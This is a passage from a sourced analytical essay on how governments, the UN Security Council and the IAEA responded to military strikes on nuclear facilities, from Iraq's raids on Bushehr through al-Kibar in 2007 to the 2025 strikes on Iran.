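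The Security Council never adopted a resolution on Bushehr. When it demanded a ceasefire in July 1987, it deplored the bombing of cities, attacks on neutral shipping and the use of chemical weapons, but not the raids on the reactors. There were several reasons, and no one can say which mattered most. Iraq never admitted the attacks, the plant could not contaminate anyone, few governments wanted Iran to win, and the war was already killing so many people that damage to a workshop seemed minor. Self-defence is a weaker explanation than it was for Iran's raid, because Iraq had started the war, though by 1984 Iran was fighting on Iraqi soil and refusing a ceasefire. In both cases, other governments treated the raids as incidents of a war. Some lawyers would ask them to take the same view of Israel's strikes on Iran in 2025.

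### What the IAEA's General Conference declared

Iran had more success when it asked for a general rule. In August 1985 it proposed that the IAEA's General Conference discuss the protection of nuclear installations, and it then sponsored a draft with ten other states, eight of them Latin American. The conference adopted it on 27 September as resolution 444. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eightieth Plenary Meeting* (1986) shows that Iran also co-sponsored Iraq's draft against Israel that same afternoon. Resolution 444 named no attacker, so governments that did not want to discuss Bushehr could easily support it.

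Governments still cite five texts on attacks against nuclear installations. The first four appear together in the IAEA's *Prohibition of All Armed Attacks Against Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes* (1991), and the fifth is the IAEA's *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009).

| Text | Position on attacks | Practical steps |
|---|---|---|
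| Resolution 407 (1983) | Attacks on peaceful installations "should be explicitly prohibited" | Urges states to work for binding rules |
| Resolution 444 (1985) | Any attack on a peaceful facility, or threat of one, violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA's Statute | Urges binding rules again, and promises that the IAEA will examine any attack |
| Resolution 475 (1987) | States need to prohibit attacks that could release radioactivity | Lets the director-general do technical studies for negotiators |
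| Resolution 533 (1990) | Repeats the 1985 sentence in the preamble | Holds that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the Security Council to act immediately, and encourages states to help the victim |
| Decision of 2009 | Notes the 1985 sentence | None |

None of these texts is legally binding, because the agency's Statute allows the General Conference to discuss questions and make recommendations but not to make law for its members. In one paragraph of Resolution 444, the conference "considers" attacks unlawful, and in the next it urges governments to adopt binding rules against them, which it could not make itself. The two paragraphs are compatible because the Charter already forbids most attacks on another country, whatever the target, but no treaty gave peaceful nuclear sites as a class any extra protection. A Dutch delegate likewise said in 1990 that states had to judge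 an attack on a reactor by the Charter, like any other use of force.

Resolution 444 covers "any armed attack" and does not mention the Charter's exceptions for self-defence and Council-authorised force. Read literally, it bars even a country fighting off an invasion from attacking a reactor, which probably few of its supporters intended.

In September 1990, Iran proposed resolution 533, and the debate and votes showed how far members disagreed (IAEA, *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Second Plenary Meeting*, 1990). The American delegate, Kennedy, said that the agency had neither the competence nor the mandate to discuss armed attacks, and that his government would not accept any advance judgment about what violated the Charter. France and West Germany also thought the agency was the wrong place for the subject. By that reasoning, the Board could not have condemned Israel in 1981.

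India wanted to replace the word "safeguarded" with "peaceful", arguing that bombing an uninspected reactor would spread just as much radiation. Egypt answered that all civilian installations were supposed to be under safeguards, and the conference rejected the change by 55 votes to 10. The vote limited the protection to safeguarded installations, which rewarded states for accepting inspection. It also lost Iran the support of states that had uninspected plants or disliked the distinction. Cuba and Chile gave the distinction as their reason for abstaining.

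The resolution passed by 46 votes to 7, with 28 abstentions. The Soviet Union and China voted for it. The United States, France and Japan voted against, as did Argentina and Brazil, which had both sponsored the 1985 text. Britain, Canada and West Germany abstained. Iraq voted in favour, but its delegate had serious reservations about the reference to facilities "under construction", arguing that the term "nuclear facility" did not cover them. His reading would have excluded Bushehr and arguably Osirak.

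Iran tried again in 2009, this time with its own enrichment program under threat. It got a decision recording that members had discussed the subject thoroughly and noted the earlier resolutions. An American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, *IAEA/GC/Middle East Outcomes* (2009), credits pressure from the director-general and a "constructive" American approach with weakening the Iranian initiative. The diplomats were reporting their own success to Washington, but the decision's lack of substance supports their account.

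### The bombing of Iraq's nuclear sites, 1991–1998

The promises in resolutions 444 and 533 were first tested in January 1991, within four months of the 1990 vote. During the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, American aircraft bombed Tuwaitha and wrecked a working research reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council had authorised the use of force in resolution 678, so this was not a unilateral strike. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, which had all voted for resolution 533, had troops in the coalition.

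Resolution 444 had declared that the agency would examine any armed attack on a peaceful installation, but the Board of Governors did not discuss the bombing when Blix mentioned it in February. It still had not done so by August, he reported to the General Conference. Members could reasonably say that the Security Council had authorised the war, but that did not settle whether the coalition should have bombed a fuelled reactor near a large city. The Council turned to Iraq's nuclear program in April, when it ordered Iraq to give up its weapons-usable nuclear material and put the IAEA in charge of removing it.

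The agency acted more quickly that summer when fighting threatened the Krško power plant in Yugoslavia. On 4 July its acting director-general wrote to the Yugoslav president asking him to confirm that no military action would endanger the plant, and he received a reply within four days. Damage to the operating plant could have contaminated several countries, so the IAEA's staff could act on safety grounds without judging either side in the war.

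Two later attacks on Iraq were closer to unilateral strikes. On 17 January 1993 the United States fired some 45 cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, an industrial complex near Baghdad where Iraq had made parts for enriching uranium. Iraq had been obstructing flights by UN inspectors, and the Security Council had warned it of serious consequences. Britain supported the strike. France, whose aircraft had joined a raid on Iraqi air defences four days earlier, said this strike went beyond the Council's resolutions.

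In December 1998, after the UN's chief weapons inspector reported that Iraq was again blocking his work, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four nights, hitting targets that included suspected weapons sites, barracks, air defences and command posts. The two governments argued that Iraq's breach of the 1991 ceasefire terms had revived the Security Council's original permission to use force. Russia and China rejected this argument at a Council meeting on the first night, and Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London. The Council adopted nothing, since the United States and Britain could each veto a resolution. The IAEA's inspectors had left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return until November 2002.

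The argument in both cases was about who could enforce the Council's resolutions. Hardly anyone mentioned a right to peaceful nuclear energy or an attack on the safeguards system, the themes that had dominated in 1981. By then the Council had found Iraq in breach of its safeguards obligations, and few governments would have defended the sites.

### Counting the attacks

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, uses a data set of cases like these from 1941 to 2000, starting with the Allied campaign against Germany's wartime program. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether one had attacked the other's nuclear facilities or its leaders had seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two had a history of violent conflict,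 when the country with the program was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policies diverged widely.

The total number of strikes depends on the unit of counting. Iraq hit Bushehr at least seven times, but in only five calendar years, so a yearly count records five attacks. Whether a strike took place during a war can also be unclear. Iran's 1980 raid, the Bushehr raids and the 1991 bombing clearly did. Israel's 1981 raid did not, unless one accepts Israel's argument that Israel and Iraq were still at war. The 1993 and 1998 strikes are harder to classify because they took place during a ceasefire that the attackers said Iraq had broken.

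Fuhrmann and Kreps studied why states attack, and their data do not record how other governments responded. An attack that was unanimously condemned therefore looks the same as one that drew no comment. The data also cannot show how often the prospect of condemnation kept a government from considering a strike, because strikes that were never seriously discussed are not counted as cases.

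## The silence after the strike on al-Kibar, 2007

Early on 6 September 2007, Israeli warplanes destroyed a building near al-Kibar, close to the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American intelligence later described it as a nearly finished reactor that Syria had been building in secret since 2001 with North Korean help, modelled on the reactor that produced North Korea's plutonium. Hardly any government objected to the strike, although the UN Security Council had unanimously condemned a similar raid in 1981 in Resolution 487.

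### What Israel and Syria admitted

Syria itself announced the incident that morning. A military spokesman said that air defences had driven off Israeli aircraft, which dropped ammunition on empty land and did no damage, according to Crail's *NK-Syria Nuclear Connection Questionable*. When Israeli reporters asked their prime minister, Ehud Olmert, about it, he replied, "I don't know what you are talking about," according to The New York Sun's *Syria May Call on U.N. After Alleged Clash With Israel*. Israel's military censors let journalists repeat only what foreign media had already published. George W. Bush's administration, which had apparently discussed the site with Israel beforehand, ordered its officials to say nothing.

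Syria's ambassador to the UN, Bashar Ja'afari, told reporters that he would "most likely" ask the Security Council to meet that afternoon. Diplomats from the Council's permanent members said they had received no request. Three days later he instead sent a letter, published as *Identical letters dated 9 September 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (2007). In it he accused Israel of aggression and of defying the Charter, but described only a breach of Syrian airspace by aircraft that had dropped munitions without causing casualties or damage. He asked only that the UN circulate the letter as a document.

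Russia may have encouraged this restraint. *Israeli Airstrike in Syria* (Weitz, 2007), a compilation of reactions from the first eight weeks, cites a report that a Russian deputy foreign minister urged Syria to go no further than a letter of protest. Kinsella's opinion column *Muted and confused reaction to Syrian raid* says, without giving a source, that Syria circulated a draft resolution condemning the raid but did not press for a debate. The Security Council took no decision either way. Syria's foreign minister, Walid Moallem, later complained to the General Assembly that the Council had failed to condemn the attack, according to UN News' *Syrian Foreign Minister says Security Council should condemn Israeli acts*, although his government's letter had not asked it to.

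Syria kept changing its story. Ja'afari said on 15 September, "There was no target." The vice-president, Farouq al-Shara, said that the Israelis had hit an agricultural research centre belonging to the Arab League, but the centre denied this in a statement. On 1 October President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that Israel had struck a military building. Weitz quotes him as calling it abandoned, while the Arms Control Association's *Clues Emerge Surrounding Airstrike in Syria* reports that he said it was still under construction. Within a day or two Israel's censor allowed the media to report that the air force had attacked "a military target deep inside Syria". Neither government said what the building was for. Meanwhile, Syria was levelling the ruins, and within weeks it had put up a new building on top of them.

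### The first reactions abroad

Other governments made a few statements in the first days after the strike. Arab News' *Israel Hurting Peace Effort, Arab League Says* (2007) collected the earliest, while Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Turkey Lines Up Alongside Syria to Condemn Israeli Incursions* and Ynet's *N. Korea* reported the two strongest.

| Speaker | Statement in September 2007 | Kind of reaction |
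|---|---|---|
| United States | The White House declined to comment | Silence |
| Russia | Spoke of "extreme concern" | Concern |
| Egypt | Said that the violations of airspace added to tension | Concern |
| Iran | Accused Israel of trying to spread insecurity | Criticism that stops short of condemnation |
| Arab League | Called the Israeli "maneuvers" unacceptable | Condemnation of the flight, with no mention of a bombing |
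| Turkey | Took "a harsh view" of the flight into Syria and called it unacceptable | Condemnation of the flight |
| North Korea | Denounced a "very dangerous provocation" and offered Syria full support | Condemnation |

Spector and Cohen write that no Arab government commented on the attack and that only North Korea condemned it. Weitz writes that no Arab government except Syria commented formally, and both accounts quote an Egyptian weekly on the "synchronized silence of the Arab world". Both slightly overstate the silence, since Egypt and the Arab League had protested by 7 September, though only about an overflight, which was all Syria had reported. Arab governments said nothing more when American newspapers began to write about a reactor.

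Turkey also had a grievance, because Israeli aircraft had dropped fuel tanks on its side of the border. The Israeli diplomat Alon Liel said Israel could stay silent about Syria but "we owe the Turks an explanation". Olmert apologised to Turkey in October and acknowledged that the planes might have entered its airspace, Solar Daily reported. Israel did not apologise to Syria, which had not put itself in a position to demand an apology.

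North Korea's protest aroused suspicion because so little was publicly known about the target. Some Western journalists took it as a sign that North Koreans had died there. Weitz thought this might read too much into the protest, because North Korea's state media had condemned earlier Israeli flights over Syria in which nobody died. Crail cites a similarly worded condemnation from July 2006. The suspicion that North Koreans had worked on the building proved well founded, but the protest was weak evidence for it.

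### The American disclosure of April 2008

On 24 April 2008 the CIA released a twelve-minute video and briefed Congress, the press and the IAEA on the reactor. It had only "low confidence" that Syria was pursuing a weapons program, because it had found no plant for making the reactor's fuel or for extracting plutonium from the spent fuel. But it judged the reactor unsuitable for generating electricity or research, which left few other uses.

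Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director-general, replied the next day in *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008). He reminded Syria that it had to report any nuclear facility it planned to build. He deplored that nobody had given the agency the intelligence in time to check it, a complaint that applied to Washington as much as to Israel. He also said that Israel's unilateral use of force undermined "the due process of verification". He defended the inspectors' role without invoking the Charter, but he later told Newsweek that Israel had "violated the rules of international law", according to Benhorin's *Elbaradei*.

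Governments did not follow his lead. The Security Council met on the day of his statement to extend the work of its committee on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the official summary of the debate mentions neither the reactor nor the raid. At a two-week meeting of NPT members in Geneva that followed, the United States and Canada accused Syria of breaking its obligations without mentioning the bombing. Syria did not complain about the bombing either, and its delegate reaffirmed the country's commitment to the treaty.

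In June 2008, ElBaradei repeated his regret to the Board of Governors and announced that he was sending inspectors (UN News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria*, 2008). The Board's official summary records no debate, and a Western official who was present told Spector and Cohen that there was none. In 1981 the Board had condemned Israel within five days.

### The finding against Syria

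IAEA inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium there. Syria then refused to discuss the building or let them return. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. On 9 June its Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) never names Israel. The Board came closest to judging the strike in the preamble, where it noted that the director-general had expressed regret that force was used before the agency could establish the facts.

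The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent, so just under half of the Board supported the finding. Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* lists the opponents as Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, India, Peru and South Africa were among those that abstained. Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that diplomats from abstaining governments told him they abstained because "very likely" was not proof and the agency had relied on intelligence from other countries. Some members also worried about adding to the pressure on Syria while its government was violently suppressing protests.

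They also cited the success of the raid in Syria's defence. Russia said that the site no longer existed and so could not threaten international peace. A diplomat from an abstaining country agreed that "if there ever was a threat, it was destroyed by the Israelis." Neither was approving the strike, but a government that reasoned this way had little reason to want a debate on Israel's or Syria's conduct. The secretary-general passed the finding to the Security Council on 16 June (United Nations, *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General*, 2011), where China and Russia could each veto any action against Syria.

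The building's purpose remained in question for another fifteen years. Inspectors took new samples in 2024, the year Assad fell, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* reports that they contained man-made uranium particles. The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the agency unrestricted access in 2025. Excavation then uncovered cooling equipment that inspectors found "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

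In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor and had made its fuel domestically. The agency had found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly as fuel. Reuters' *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* reports that the director-general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been "almost completed" and was very efficient at making material for weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". He also thought it "very possible" that Syria had set off explosions at the site to hinder an investigation, according to The Times of Israel's *Secret Syrian nuclear reactor bombed by Israel in 2007 was almost complete* (2026). Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia submitted the Board resolution that accompanied the end of the inquiry, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog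 probe* (2026).

The fuel plant that the CIA could not find in 2008 did exist, and Syria was closer to running the reactor than the agency could show at the time. Syria was still not close to a nuclear attack on anyone, because it had yet to start the reactor, irradiate the fuel, extract the plutonium and build a weapon. The raid was therefore a preventive strike, whether or not Israel was right about the building.

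### Why so few governments objected

Israel formally acknowledged the strike in March 2018, more than ten years after it took place, but governments still said very little. *The Al-Kibar Strike* (Chachko, 2018) found no further condemnation in the days after the acknowledgment. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian ambassador, had given the explanation governments preferred at a forum in Washington in June 2008. He said that those in the region had held back because the parties had released so little information, and that they would probably speak once the IAEA had made its first inquiries. They did not, at least not individually, when the inspectors reported or when Israel acknowledged the strike.

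For the first weeks, though, Fahmy's explanation is convincing. The officials involved explained in 2018 that Israel had kept quiet so that Assad could deny any loss and would feel no pressure to retaliate. Assad's denial also protected Israel. He could not ask the Security Council to condemn the destruction of a reactor without admitting that he had built one, which would have brought the inspectors. Other states would have had to protest more loudly than Syria itself, over facts that Syria disputed.

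Mutual denial cannot fully explain the silence, even in cases that look alike. Iran complained for years about Iraq's raids on Bushehr and got no resolution from the Security Council. Persistent complaints from the attacked state help, but they are not enough to secure a resolution.

The secrecy of the reactor probably mattered more as time passed. In 1981 the IAEA could say that Israel had attacked its safeguards, because its inspectors had been visiting Osirak, but they had never seen al-Kibar. Any government that took up Syria's case after April 2008 would have had to defend an undeclared reactor built with help from North Korea, which had tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. That difficulty does not explain the silence of September 2007, when most governments did not know what the target was, though Israel had reportedly shared its evidence with the United States and several other key states.

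Syria also had few friends. It had antagonised Arab governments through its interference in Lebanon and its alliance with Iran. The Security Council was pursuing the killers of Rafik Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister, and Syrian officials were under suspicion. Iraq had much more support in 1981, when even Egypt wrote to the Council.

It is harder to establish whether Arab governments kept quiet because they feared Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel sends Middle East a message with Syrian airstrike* quoted an Egyptian analyst who thought that Saudi Arabia and others were happy about the raid, and an Iranian-born analyst who said that the absence of condemnation worried Tehran. In *Arab leaders mum after Israel claims Syrian reactor strike*, Siryoti (2018) quoted an unnamed Egyptian official who said that President Hosni Mubarak's government "didn't shed any tears" over the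 reactor. But Siryoti was writing for a pro-government Israeli newspaper, and his sources were speaking eleven years after the strike. The Egyptian official also spoke of alarm at a Syrian bomb, not an Iranian one. The evidence that Arab governments were relieved by Syria's setback is therefore somewhat better than the evidence that fear of Iran kept them quiet. The official also described a newer motive for silence in 2018, saying that President Abdel Fattah el-Sissi had told his ministers to avoid the subject because he wanted less talk of Egypt's security cooperation with Israel.

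Iran said little after its first criticism of the strike, even though Syria was its closest ally. Spector and Cohen suggest that it may have wanted to avoid attention, particularly if it had helped to build the reactor, which a German news magazine had alleged but nobody has proved.

Governments outside the region had another reason to stay quiet about the strike. The United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea were negotiating with North Korea over its nuclear program, and a public argument about a North Korean reactor in Syria could have ended the talks. South Korea's negotiator asked what was left to discuss, given that North Korea had promised not to export nuclear technology. China briefly postponed a round of the talks, reportedly because it feared the Americans would raise Syria.

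Spector and Cohen considered most of these motives in 2008 and concluded that they did not fully explain the silence. They saw a growing worry that the treaty system could not enforce its own rules. By the time of the raid, the Security Council had twice ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran had continued. Had Israel gone to the IAEA, Syria could have stalled, cleared the site or surrounded it with air defences. An attack after the reactor was running might have spread radioactive material. Spector and Cohen thought that calling the silence an endorsement of preventive strikes would be an overstatement. But because the silence lasted, they inferred that states were becoming "cautiously more tolerant" of such strikes.

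It is plausible that governments stayed silent because they had grown more tolerant of preventive force, but this is hard to test, since governments that merely disliked Assad would also have said nothing. The best support is the change in the American response. In 1981 the United States faulted Israel for not exhausting peaceful means. Israel had apparently not tried any before the 2007 strike, and the American government knew this but did not object.

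### Whether silence counts as acceptance

International lawyers care about the silence because part of the law on force is customary. A customary rule exists when states generally behave in a certain way and do so because they accept it as law, an attitude that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Silence can therefore help to change the law. The argument that it did so after al-Kibar has five steps:

1. A customary rule can change when states act against it and other states accept what they did as lawful.
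2. Israel destroyed a reactor that posed no imminent threat, so its raid is an instance of states using preventive force.
3. A long failure to react can be evidence of acceptance if states were able to react and the circumstances called for it. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the subject, says so in its draft conclusions on customary law.
4. Governments were able to react from April 2008 at the latest, and a bombing raid on another country calls for a reaction.
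5. Most of them said nothing, so their silence is some evidence that they accept preventive strikes on secret reactors.

Chachko took this argument seriously but did not adopt it. She warned against treating every silent state as a supporter of such strikes, and she conceded that Israel had never publicly explained why the raid was lawful. But she thought the muted response could mean some governments would entertain the idea in extreme cases. Al-Kibar was close to Israel, secret and military in purpose, which made the claim that this was Israel's last chance to act more believable than it had been for Osirak.

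The law professor Kevin Jon Heller answered her a day later in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence*, published on Opinio Juris. He argued that the raid could not count as practice in favour of a new rule because Israel had not invoked one. He cited the Nicaragua judgment of 1986, in which the International Court of Justice held that it could not "ascribe to States legal views which they do not themselves advance". Israel might have thought the raid illegal and gone ahead anyway. Heller also argued that the circumstances did not call for a reaction. A government that hears a legal claim has to answer it or risk seeming to agree, but Israel had made no claim, so other governments could stay silent without that risk.

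Chachko replied that the Commission had set no such limit. Its commentary covers practice that affects the interests of the silent state, usually for the worse, which might include the strike itself or Israel's admission of it. She added that Heller was also guessing when he said that governments would have protested an explicit claim.

Heller has the stronger argument about practice. Silence can show that governments accept a rule only if someone has put the rule to them. The Begin doctrine of 1981 is a policy, and Israel did not offer it as its legal defence in 2007. Heller's point about whether a reaction was called for is weaker. Israel had let its media report in October 2007 that it had attacked Syria, and a government can say that bombing a neighbour breaks the Charter without knowing the attacker's legal theory.

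*Quantum of Silence* (2019), by Dustin Lewis, Naz Modirzadeh and Gabriella Blum of Harvard Law School, examines when inaction by states or the Security Council can affect the law on the use of force. It also catalogues the letters in which governments have told the Council they were acting in self-defence, but Israel sent none about al-Kibar.

A reader commenting on Heller's post pointed out evidence that both sides of the exchange had also overlooked. At its summit in August 2012, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 states, had "condemned the Israeli attack against a Syrian facility" and called it a flagrant violation of the Charter. The condemnation came five years after the strike, deep in a long document from a meeting that Iran hosted, and it committed no individual government to much. Even so, it is hard to say that those states silently accepted the strike. The condemnation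 also shows that they could call the attack unlawful without waiting for Israel to defend it.

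## The divided reaction to the strikes on Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran before dawn on 13 June 2025. Its aircraft hit the enrichment plant at Natanz, but also military bases, missile sites, senior generals and nuclear scientists. The strikes continued for twelve days. The United States joined on 22 June with bombers and submarine-launched missiles, and hit only the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

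Several governments that condemned Israel's strikes expressed only concern about the American raid, which was narrower and ended within hours. The choice of target alone cannot explain the difference, since Israel and the United States both bombed Natanz.

### The Board's finding of 12 June

The day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against the country in 20 years, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). The Board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the text. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports 19 votes in favour, 11 abstentions and three votes against, from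 China, Russia and Burkina Faso. Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote. The finding had slightly more support than the 2011 finding against Syria, but 16 of the 35 governors did not vote for it.

In its 2025 resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA Board commended the inspectors' work as "professional, independent and impartial". Iran called the resolution political and announced the same day that it would set up a new enrichment plant "in a secure location".

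When Israel attacked, the Board had found Iran in breach but had not yet reported it to the Security Council. That required a separate resolution, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains, and the Board adopted one only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

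The Board also did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director-general, told CNN a few days into the war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. But Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. In 1981 the Security Council had noted that inspectors were satisfied with Iraq, and nobody could credibly say the same of Iran. Russia's ambassador nevertheless told the Council that Iran was "strictly complying" with its obligations, although the Board had just found that it was not.

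He also accused the Western drafters of encouraging Israel by creating an "illusion of permissiveness". The vote probably did not cause the attack, which Israel had apparently prepared long in advance. But other governments that did not want to criticise Israel could use the finding to criticise Iran instead, as Denmark and France did the next day.

### The first Council meeting

The Security Council met on the afternoon of 13 June at Iran's request. Six of its fifteen members rejected the Israeli strikes, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9936th meeting* (2025). Russia and Pakistan strongly condemned the strikes as violations of the UN Charter. Algeria called them an act of aggression. Guyana, which held the presidency, said that the attack "contravenes the principles enshrined in the Charter" but did not use the word "condemn". China condemned Israel for violating Iran's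 sovereignty and territorial integrity, without saying outright that it had broken the Charter.

Sierra Leone is the least certain case of the six. Its ambassador deplored "the unlawful use of force", but he said this before turning to the day's agenda and did not name Israel. When he addressed the strikes, he said only that such force "raises significant concerns under international law".

Pakistan reminded the Council of Resolution 487 on Osirak, and Iran's ambassador blamed the new attack on the Council's failure to enforce that resolution. Algeria repeated Iraq's old complaint about Israel's own nuclear program.

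Many speakers objected to the timing of Israel's attack, which came two days before Iran and the United States were due to resume talks in Oman. Algeria asked, "Why now?" Greece, though sympathetic to Israel, said it was particularly concerned about escalation while the talks were under way.

Five members expressed concern without clearly judging the strikes, though they differed a good deal among themselves:

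- Slovenia came closest to condemnation. Its ambassador called strikes on civilian infrastructure unacceptable anywhere and said that only a political solution was legitimate.
- Somalia warned that force against a sovereign state, "regardless of the justification", could undermine international law.
- South Korea condemned "all actions" that endangered the region, which accuses nobody in particular. It added that, with a neighbour that violates its own non-proliferation obligations, it took Iran's enrichment seriously.
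- Panama said that it could not yet draw firm conclusions about the extent of Iran's breaches or the risks. It had voted to condemn Israel in 1981.
- Britain was "deeply concerned" by the strikes, stressed that it had taken no part in them and said that Israel needed to protect its people.

France and Greece both reaffirmed Israel's right "to protect itself and ensure its security". The phrase suggests self-defence without using the UN Charter's term, and neither government said that Israel had exercised this right by bombing Iran. Denmark criticised only Iran and did not mention Israel by name.

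The United States came closest to defending the attack, but kept some distance from it. Its representative said that every nation may defend itself and that "Israel is no exception". He said "Israel advised us" that the strikes were necessary, without making that claim himself, and emphasised that American forces were not involved. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had described the operation as "unilateral". The United States joined the war nine days later.

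Two states in the region that were not on the Security Council also condemned Israel. Kuwait, speaking for the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, called the attack a flagrant violation of Iran's sovereignty and a dangerous precedent. Iraq, which had fought Iran for eight years in the 1980s, protested against both the attack and Israel's use of Iraqi airspace to carry it out.

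Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, told members that his country had come "not for permission, but for recognition". Only the United States offered anything like recognition.

### The meetings of 20 and 22 June

The Council met again on 20 June, again at Iran's request, and positions had barely changed. Grossi warned members that a direct hit on the Bushehr power plant could release a great deal of radioactivity. Iraq had bombed the plant in the 1980s, but it was then an empty shell. The clearest change was that Dorothy Shea, the acting American ambassador, said the United States supported Israel's actions against Iran's nuclear ambitions. A week earlier, her colleague had only relayed Israel's explanation. Also on 20 June, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany met their Iranian counterpart in Geneva to try to revive negotiations.

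Two days later the Council was discussing an attack by the United States, one of its permanent members. The United Nations' *United States Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Facilities Marks 'Perilous Turn'* reports that the secretary-general, António Guterres, called the attack a "perilous turn". Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone disputed or rejected the legality of the strikes. Pakistan condemned the bombing even though its government had announced the day before that it would nominate Donald Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize.

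Sierra Leone gave the most careful legal reasoning. Its delegate said that the United States had acted without the Council's authorisation and without a clear claim of self-defence "in response to an imminent attack". A Sierra Leonean delegate had applied much the same test to Israel in 1981. Under this test, a state could strike first if an attack were imminent. Algeria seemed unwilling to allow that exception, saying that the Council could not tolerate "so-called pre-emptive strikes".

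Other states were milder than they had been on 13 June. Guyana had said then that Israel's attack contravened Charter principles, but the UN's summary of 22 June includes only its appeal to both sides to avoid a "tit for tat loop of violence". Guyana may have been more cautious because it relied on American support against Venezuela, which claims most of Guyana's territory. Kuwait, again speaking for the Gulf monarchies, had condemned Israel on 13 June but now called for an immediate end to military action.

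European members addressed most of their requests to Iran. France implored it not to retaliate, Denmark urged it to return to negotiations, and Greece wanted inspectors to check its enriched uranium. Iran's ambassador replied that his country could hardly return to talks it had never left. In the chamber, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes.

### The draft by Russia, China and Pakistan

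On 22 June Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft Security Council resolution that condemned the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under safeguards and called for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire. The draft named neither Israel nor the United States, presumably to make it easier to support. China and Russia used that day's meeting to urge members to vote for it, and the sponsors asked for comments by the evening of 23 June.

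That evening Trump announced that Israel and Iran had agreed to a ceasefire. The sponsors never put their draft to a vote. The Council met on 24 June, after what the United Nations described as "a brokered ceasefire", and discussed the 2015 resolution endorsing the earlier nuclear agreement with Iran.

The ceasefire removed the draft's most urgent purpose, leaving only the condemnation, which the United States would certainly have vetoed. The sponsors may also have lacked the votes to pass it. Judging by the speeches, they could count on five of the nine votes they needed (their own three, Algeria's and Sierra Leone's) and probably a sixth from Guyana. Even with Somalia and Slovenia, both plausible supporters, the sponsors would have needed Panama, South Korea or another European government willing to oppose Washington. With only eight votes, the draft would have failed without the United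 States having to cast an embarrassing veto.

The draft was milder than Resolution 487 because it named no attacker, but it had little prospect of passing. The United States had been willing to negotiate over how harshly to condemn its ally Israel in 1981, but it was much less likely to vote for a text that condemned its own bombing.

### What the groups of states said

Many governments took a position only through negotiated joint statements. The verbs in these statements varied between groups, and several groups used different verbs for the two attacks.

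| Group | On Israel's strikes | On the American strikes |
|---|---|---|
| G7, seven large Western-aligned economies | Leaders "affirm that Israel has a right to defend itself" (16 June) | Foreign ministers backed the ceasefire and judged neither attack |
| Britain, France and Germany | "Affirm our support for the security of Israel" (22 June) | Mentioned the strikes without comment and "urge Iran" not to destabilise the region |
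| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group led by China and Russia | "Strongly condemn" (14 June) | "Strongly condemn", in a declaration of 1 September that named both attackers |
| 21 Arab, African and Muslim-majority states | "Categorical rejection and condemnation" (16 June) | Issued before the American strikes |
| Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, 57 members | Condemned Israel's "aggression" (22 June) | Directed no condemnation at the United States |
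| BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies | "Grave concern" (24 June), then "condemn" (6 July) | The same sentences, which covered all strikes "since 13 June" and named no attacker |

The G7 leaders also called Iran "the principal source of regional instability and terror", but they did not call the strikes lawful. Japan signed the statement, although three days earlier its foreign minister had strongly condemned Israel for using force while diplomacy was still going on.

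BRICS hardened its position over time. In June its members, including Iran, said that the strikes violated international law and the UN Charter, but expressed only concern about them. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro two weeks later, they repeated the legal judgment and condemned the strikes. This order is unusual, because governments tend to condemn an act more readily than they call it illegal. Leaving out the attackers' names probably helped members with close ties to Washington, particularly India and the United Arab Emirates, accept the rest of the text.

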